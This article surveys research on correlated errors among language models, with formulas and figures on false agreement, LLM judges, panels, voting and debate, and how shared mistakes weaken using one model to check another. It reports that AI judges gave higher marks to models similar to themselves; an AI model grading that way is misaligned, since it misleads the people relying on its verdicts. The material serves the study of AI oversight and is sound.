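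For errors that coincide, let *E*₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second model. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is the rate of false agreement minus *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation *ρ* is this covariance divided by both standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

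The table applies this to error rates of 10 and 5 per cent.

| Correlation | False agreement | First model's errors that the second rejects | Second model's errors that the first rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% | 51% |
| 0.69 (full overlap) | 5% | 50% | 0% |

The correlation between the two models' errors can't exceed 0.69 here because the first model makes twice as many errors as the second. Even if the first model makes every error the second makes, the second catches half of the first's errors, while the first catches none of the second's.

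These rates are shares of the false claims, but a user wants to know what share of the jointly accepted claims are false. That also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and both models accept 90 per cent of true claims. If half of all claims are false, about 3 per cent of the jointly accepted ones are false. If nine in ten are false, the share rises to about 20 per cent.

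### Different models, same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

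Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, coming from the same company raised the matching rate by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models with a score that corrects for accuracy:

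similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would be expected to agree 65.3 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 75 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.097/0.347, or about 0.28. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. When models from different developers were grouped by accuracy, those in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other.

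Nobody has established why better models make more similar mistakes. One possibility is that they no longer make arbitrary mistakes, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions where they tend to choose the same wrong answer. But Goel and colleagues found that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions.

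Faulty test questions explain some of the most extreme cases of models agreeing on a wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and six of the seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Such questions are rare, though, and every pair of models shared more wrong answers than chance would produce.

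A preference for certain option letters could also make wrong answers match. Ding allowed for this when comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 27 to 38 per cent. Each comparison included only 12 to 15 questions that both models got wrong.

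Overlapping errors also distort the marks that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 against 41 per cent). After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen when a judge compares answers with its own. The judge accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given, and rejects a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

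### A lower bound that needs no answer key

The false-agreement formula can only be used if we know which claims are false. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to detect some shared errors without knowing this. It extends the contradiction test from one model to two by asking both models about each claim and its opposite.

In one pair of contradictory statements, the first is that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and the second is that it is larger. At least one statement in each pair must be false, so the share of pairs on which both models accept both statements is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

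Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs they both accept the true statement as well. The user can count these six without knowing which statements are true, so the lower bound on how often both models accept the false statement is 6 per cent. In each of the other four, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. That model has reversed the pair, so its answers contain no contradiction to count.

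Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the lower bound captured 30 to 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the four datasets with paired claims, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, but the bound could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false.

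The more coherent the models are, the fewer of their shared errors the bound can reveal. The bound also requires the statements to be exact opposites. "The notice was in time" and "the notice came after delivery" could both be true, so two models that accepted both might both be right.

Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. False agreement occurred on 13.3 per cent of false claims with the models' own answers and 9.1 per cent with one kind of probe. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, though their errors were no less correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for the models' answers).

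Among the claims that both probes accepted, those accepted with low confidence were more often false. Gorbett and colleagues ranked these claims by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. In the lowest tenth, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of all jointly accepted claims. A classifier trained on both models' activations found shared errors no better than one trained only on the activations of the more useful model.

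### Choosing a model from another family

People often choose a checker from another company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, errors were less correlated between model families than within them, but false agreement was about as common. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.26 between families and 0.36 within them, and the rates of false agreement were 8.9 and 9.8 per cent. With the other, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.42, and the rates were 8.9 and 8.4 per cent.

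The formula shows why the effect is small. Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. Lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each accepts only 15 per cent of false claims, that share falls to 6.8 per cent. A checker from a different family can therefore be a worse choice if it is less accurate.

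Two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average, which made pairings across families look worse. Without them, false agreement with the second kind of probe was 8.4 per cent both within and across families, while the first kind still showed a gain of about one point. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so testing a pair on similar questions is far more informative than knowing who made the models.

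The models judged fixed claims without reasoning first, and didn't judge text that another model had written. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's text.

### What a panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel provides. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label from 100 people.

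If *k* judges' errors have the same variance *σ*² and an average correlation *φ*, the variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*. For *m* independent judges it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors would bring that number closer to 1/0.391, or about 2.6, but never above it.

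The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items in the first dataset, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a user without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. The judges averaged 67.5 per cent on the first dataset, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by about 4.5 points on average.

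Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but far from proof. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 per cent. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37 per cent of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong together.

Judges from different companies were nearly as correlated as judges from the same company, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation.

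### Questions that every model fails

A vote can only return an answer that some model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to limit the accuracy of voting and any other method that picks one of the models' answers. If *β* is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, that accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *β*.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine *β*. The table shows which of three invented models, A, B and C, get each question wrong in two sets of four questions.

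| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | Nobody |

In both sets, each model is wrong twice and each pair of models is wrong together once, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But in the first set all three models fail on one question, which limits accuracy to 75 per cent, while the limit in the second set is 100 per cent.

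Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH-500, and all of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent). A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations had predicted that they would all fail on 2.3 per cent. In a smaller group of 18 models, all failed on the same five of 63 hard programming problems.

The MATH-500 figure is probably too high. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6 per cent on these problems, whereas Loo found that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98 per cent of the full benchmark correctly. Some of the 17 failures may therefore be correct answers that Chen's grading program didn't recognise, or replies that were cut off at the length limit.

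The answer format also changed the result. For every multiple-choice question from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then removed the options from 79 questions and had five language models grade the free-text answers. All the models being graded got the same ten questions (12.7 per cent) wrong. Multiple choice hides this kind of failure because at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is less than one in a million.

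Even well below this limit, a panel can perform worse than its best member. Across all 455 possible trios from a group of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard benchmark, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen instead combined models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage was smaller and not statistically clear on MATH-500.

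### Letting the models debate

Unlike a vote, a debate can produce an answer that none of the models gave at first. But Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that voting beat debate on school arithmetic when both used the same number of responses. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng repeated the comparison with 23 open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026). Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, giving nine responses in total, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

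| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate was better than a single answer on the last three tasks, but it didn't clearly beat voting on any of them and did worse on CommonSenseQA. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each model took the others' responses as input. Giving the copies different personas, such as a Zen master, lowered average accuracy from 84.4 to 81.9 per cent.

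Ferreira and colleagues also formed teams of three different models. When most of a team was wrong in the first round, these mixed teams overturned the majority 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical models. Debate between different models therefore does correct errors, but a vote over nine samples from the same three models was still more accurate on average than debate (89.4 against 88.4 per cent). Almost all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers.

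One drawback of debate is that reading other models' messages leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) studies debates in which reading and reasoning share the same limited number of tokens. Suppose each model has 4,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and each message from another model takes 500. In a group of three, each model reads two messages and has 2,800 tokens left to reason. In a group of eight, it reads seven and has 300 left.

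Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with voting in 980 settings, using five open models and four reasoning tasks. Voting did at least as well in 93 per cent of the settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5 per cent. The gap nearly disappeared when the models had plenty of tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate had a slight average advantage over voting, but many of its gains and losses cancelled out. All three recent studies used open models, and stronger models might make better use of each other's arguments.

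### Why a second model can still catch many repeated errors

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. These findings seem to conflict, but the second percentage is of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, whether or not Llama also got the question wrong.

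Both findings can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that one model makes 100 self-consistent errors. A second model gets 40 of those questions wrong, and 24 of its wrong answers match the first model's. The two models then agree on 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, but the second model repeats only 24 per cent of the first model's errors. If it gives the matching answer on every sample for just ten of those 24 questions, it consistently repeats only 10 per cent of the errors.

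The answer format also affects how often models are all wrong and whether their wrong answers match. Tan and colleagues used free-text questions, where two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance than on a multiple-choice question with three wrong options. Removing the options also prevents lucky guesses, so there are more questions that every model gets wrong, as Chen found. With true-or-false claims, which Gorbett and colleagues used in their tests, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

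A second model is most useful for catching errors it doesn't share with the first. This may explain why adding a second model's activations helped Tan and colleagues detect self-consistent errors but didn't help Gorbett and colleagues find shared ones. Tan and colleagues included errors that the second model might have recognised, while Gorbett and colleagues excluded those errors by examining only claims that both probes had already accepted.
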